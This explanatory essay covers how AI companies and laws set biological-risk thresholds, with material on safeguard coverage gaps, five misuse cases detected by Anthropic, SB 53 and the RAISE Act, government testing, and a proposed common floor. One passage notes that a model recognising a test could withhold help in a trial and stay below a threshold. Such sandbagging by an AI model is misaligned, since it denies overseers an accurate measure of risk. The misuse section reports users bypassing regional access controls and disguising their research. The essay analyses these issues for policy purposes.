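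Their worked example concerns cyberattacks. With their illustrative inputs, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected damage a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level to bring that damage below $1 billion. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this, and their values for s are guesses. They provide no values for biology.

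The formula is useful because it shows how much safeguards must reduce the harm, but a single average can be misleading. In an invented example, 100 people would misuse a model. Ninety of them have little skill and account for 40% of the harm it would add, and the other ten are skilled and account for 60%. If safeguards stop all of the first group and half of the second, half of the skilled group's 60% remains, so s should be 0.3. That is six times the 0.05 we would get by counting the five people in 100 who still get help. A company that reports only the share of harmful requests it blocks has not provided enough information to calculate s.

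Safeguards also reduce exposure only where the company applies them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover some contractors' use of Claude between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. A news summary on Webull reports that the company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The danger was smaller than the number of chats suggests, because contractors are a small and known group compared with the public. But anyone who assumed that the filters covered everyone would have underestimated exposure during that period.

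Stricter safeguards can also hinder legitimate users, because much of the biology that could help an attacker is also ordinary science and medicine. When Fable's safeguards flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly to help people with everyday health and educational questions. If nearly all the questions that no longer trigger a switch are harmless, the update would barely change how much dangerous help gets through. The 85% figure alone can't show whether they are, because it measures only how often the safeguards are triggered. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

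These considerations explain how the company can call a model dangerous but the risk low. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but, with its safeguards and security measures, considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". In its August risk report, the company rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. Nobody outside the company can tell how far apart "very low" and "low" are, or what value of s would justify either. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed also expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but that was a forecast, and it assumed compulsory screening of genetic orders as well.

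### The five cases from September 2026

Anthropic also learns about misuse by monitoring how people use its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity in seven areas, including biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology section describes five cases, according to McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users had bypassed regional access controls and tried to hide the purpose of their research, which could have supported the development of biological weapons.

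Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company as saying that sophisticated actors use the fact that biology has both peaceful and harmful applications to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'". That is probably true of some people, but it also makes the accusation hard to disprove. Anthropic could see what these users asked, but it couldn't be sure of their intentions from that alone. A scientist in a blocked region who wanted to study an infectious disease might hide their location for ordinary reasons.

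The cases are evidence that people with scientific training seek AI help with research that worries specialists, and that a company can detect at least some of these users. Laboratory trials and benchmarks measure neither. Because the users were scientists, the cases are more relevant to what AI adds for experts than to whether it helps novices.

Cases in which Anthropic intervened provide almost no evidence of how much uplift Claude gave. There was no comparison group, and the scientists might have found the same answers in journals or from colleagues. Measuring uplift would also require knowing whether their work succeeded and whether Claude sped it up. An intervention doesn't prove that Claude gave no help either, since a user may learn something before losing access.

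Five cases in about eight months don't show how often attempts occur. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and WDBO quotes its warning that they "aren't typical misuse". The company cannot count people it failed to detect, people who used other companies' models, or people who ran a downloaded model on their own computers. If next year's report contains ten cases, the cause might be more misuse, better detection or a different choice of what to publish. Governments could learn more by comparing Anthropic's information with their own intelligence. The company says it shares what it finds with authorities where appropriate.

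### What the law requires

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both set the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws concern the risk that a model will materially contribute to such harm, and SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident.

These definitions set a much lower bar for harm than the companies' upper thresholds. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in California, but it would be far below the scale of COVID-19 mentioned in Anthropic's April wording for CB-2, and far below the 10,000 deaths that Righetti requires for an epidemic. A company that looked only for help with enormous attacks could therefore miss attacks that the law already covers. But the definitions can't replace a threshold, because they specify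 how bad an event must be without giving a numerical probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and any sufficiently useful model has some chance of contributing to such an event.

SB 53 also lets companies decide much of what they must do. It penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard shared by all developers. A company could therefore comply fully with a weak framework, but would risk a penalty if it adopted an ambitious one and fell short. This gives companies some reason to promise less, although publishing the frameworks lets other people criticise them.

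The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include biological risks, and to report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how they can do this. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the European and Californian rules, under which outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without safety training. Their findings inform its decisions about risk and release, but Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself.

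Incident reports may eventually improve estimates of how often people misuse AI. Anterola and colleagues expect them to be especially useful for cyberattacks, where incidents are common. The reports will probably be much less informative about deaths from biological attacks, because there have been so few attacks, but reports of near misses and failed safeguards could help assessors estimate exposure.

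Governments also test models themselves, as the American and British institutes do under voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The controls on Mythos 5 have since ended, and Anthropic has restored access for some American organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

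A government with this power can overrule a company's own assessment, which none of the voluntary testing arrangements allows. Whether that leads to better decisions about biological risk depends on the quality of the government's tests. Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks and some expert red teaming, but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

### Should the companies share a threshold?

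A company that spends months testing a model and restricts it heavily may lose customers to one that does neither. If each company also defines danger for itself, both can claim to have met similar commitments. Anterola and colleagues worry that this leads to a race to the bottom, in which companies weaken their safeguards to keep up with the least careful. They propose a minimum threshold for every company and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold for itself.

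The companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", meaning how much its own model adds to the risk others have already created. This is reasonable to measure, but if every company relies on it, the overall risk could rise a lot even though each company is right that its own model adds little. Once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second can make this claim about a similar model, and then a third can do the same. A common minimum standard would prevent this by applying to every model regardless of what competitors had done.

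Cybersecurity shows what can happen without a common floor. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards because the model had reached the company's High threshold for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts but did not trigger safeguards in this way, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under a common floor based on this test, the more capable model would have triggered safeguards too. Anterola and colleagues felt able to propose such a floor because the simulation covers the whole attack, models have not yet mastered it, and people outside the AI companies can run it.

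No biological test has all of these advantages. Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, and scores on it can still rise, but it covers only some of the steps in an attack. Leading models passed its expert baseline some time ago, so a floor set at that level would apply to nearly every new model, including the programming model that matched the experts. Anthropic's trials with people are more relevant to a real attack, but other companies cannot repeat them.

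A floor based on those trials would also be unreliable. Anthropic used a doubling of participants' scores as one signal of danger. In its trials, scores rose 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, and it judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. In trials this small, those differences could be noise, as could the gap between 1.97 and 2. If the law had tied release to a threshold of 2, the outcome might have depended on which biologists took part. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and one that withheld help during a trial could stay below the threshold.

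This is why Anterola and colleagues describe the biological floor they would like but don't yet propose that anyone adopt it. The floor would depend on how much AI helps at the stages that most hold attackers back, and there are no agreed estimates of that. They consider the similar wording of the companies' lower thresholds a weak basis for a floor, since companies can agree on a phrase like "significantly help" and still disagree about whether each model meets it. Even a well-measured floor would need an authority that can audit companies and impose penalties, and none currently has that role for a shared threshold. They suggest that the EU's code of practice or a successor to SB 53 could provide that authority.

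The lack of evidence is a good reason not to write an uplift threshold into law now, but a much weaker reason for companies to keep measuring different things. They could agree on a baseline, a definition of a novice and a minimum number of participants without first agreeing on how much uplift is too much. They could also publish confidence intervals and let an outside group repeat at least one trial on each company's models. These steps would not require them to reveal dangerous details, and without them the evidence for a common threshold will accumulate slowly.
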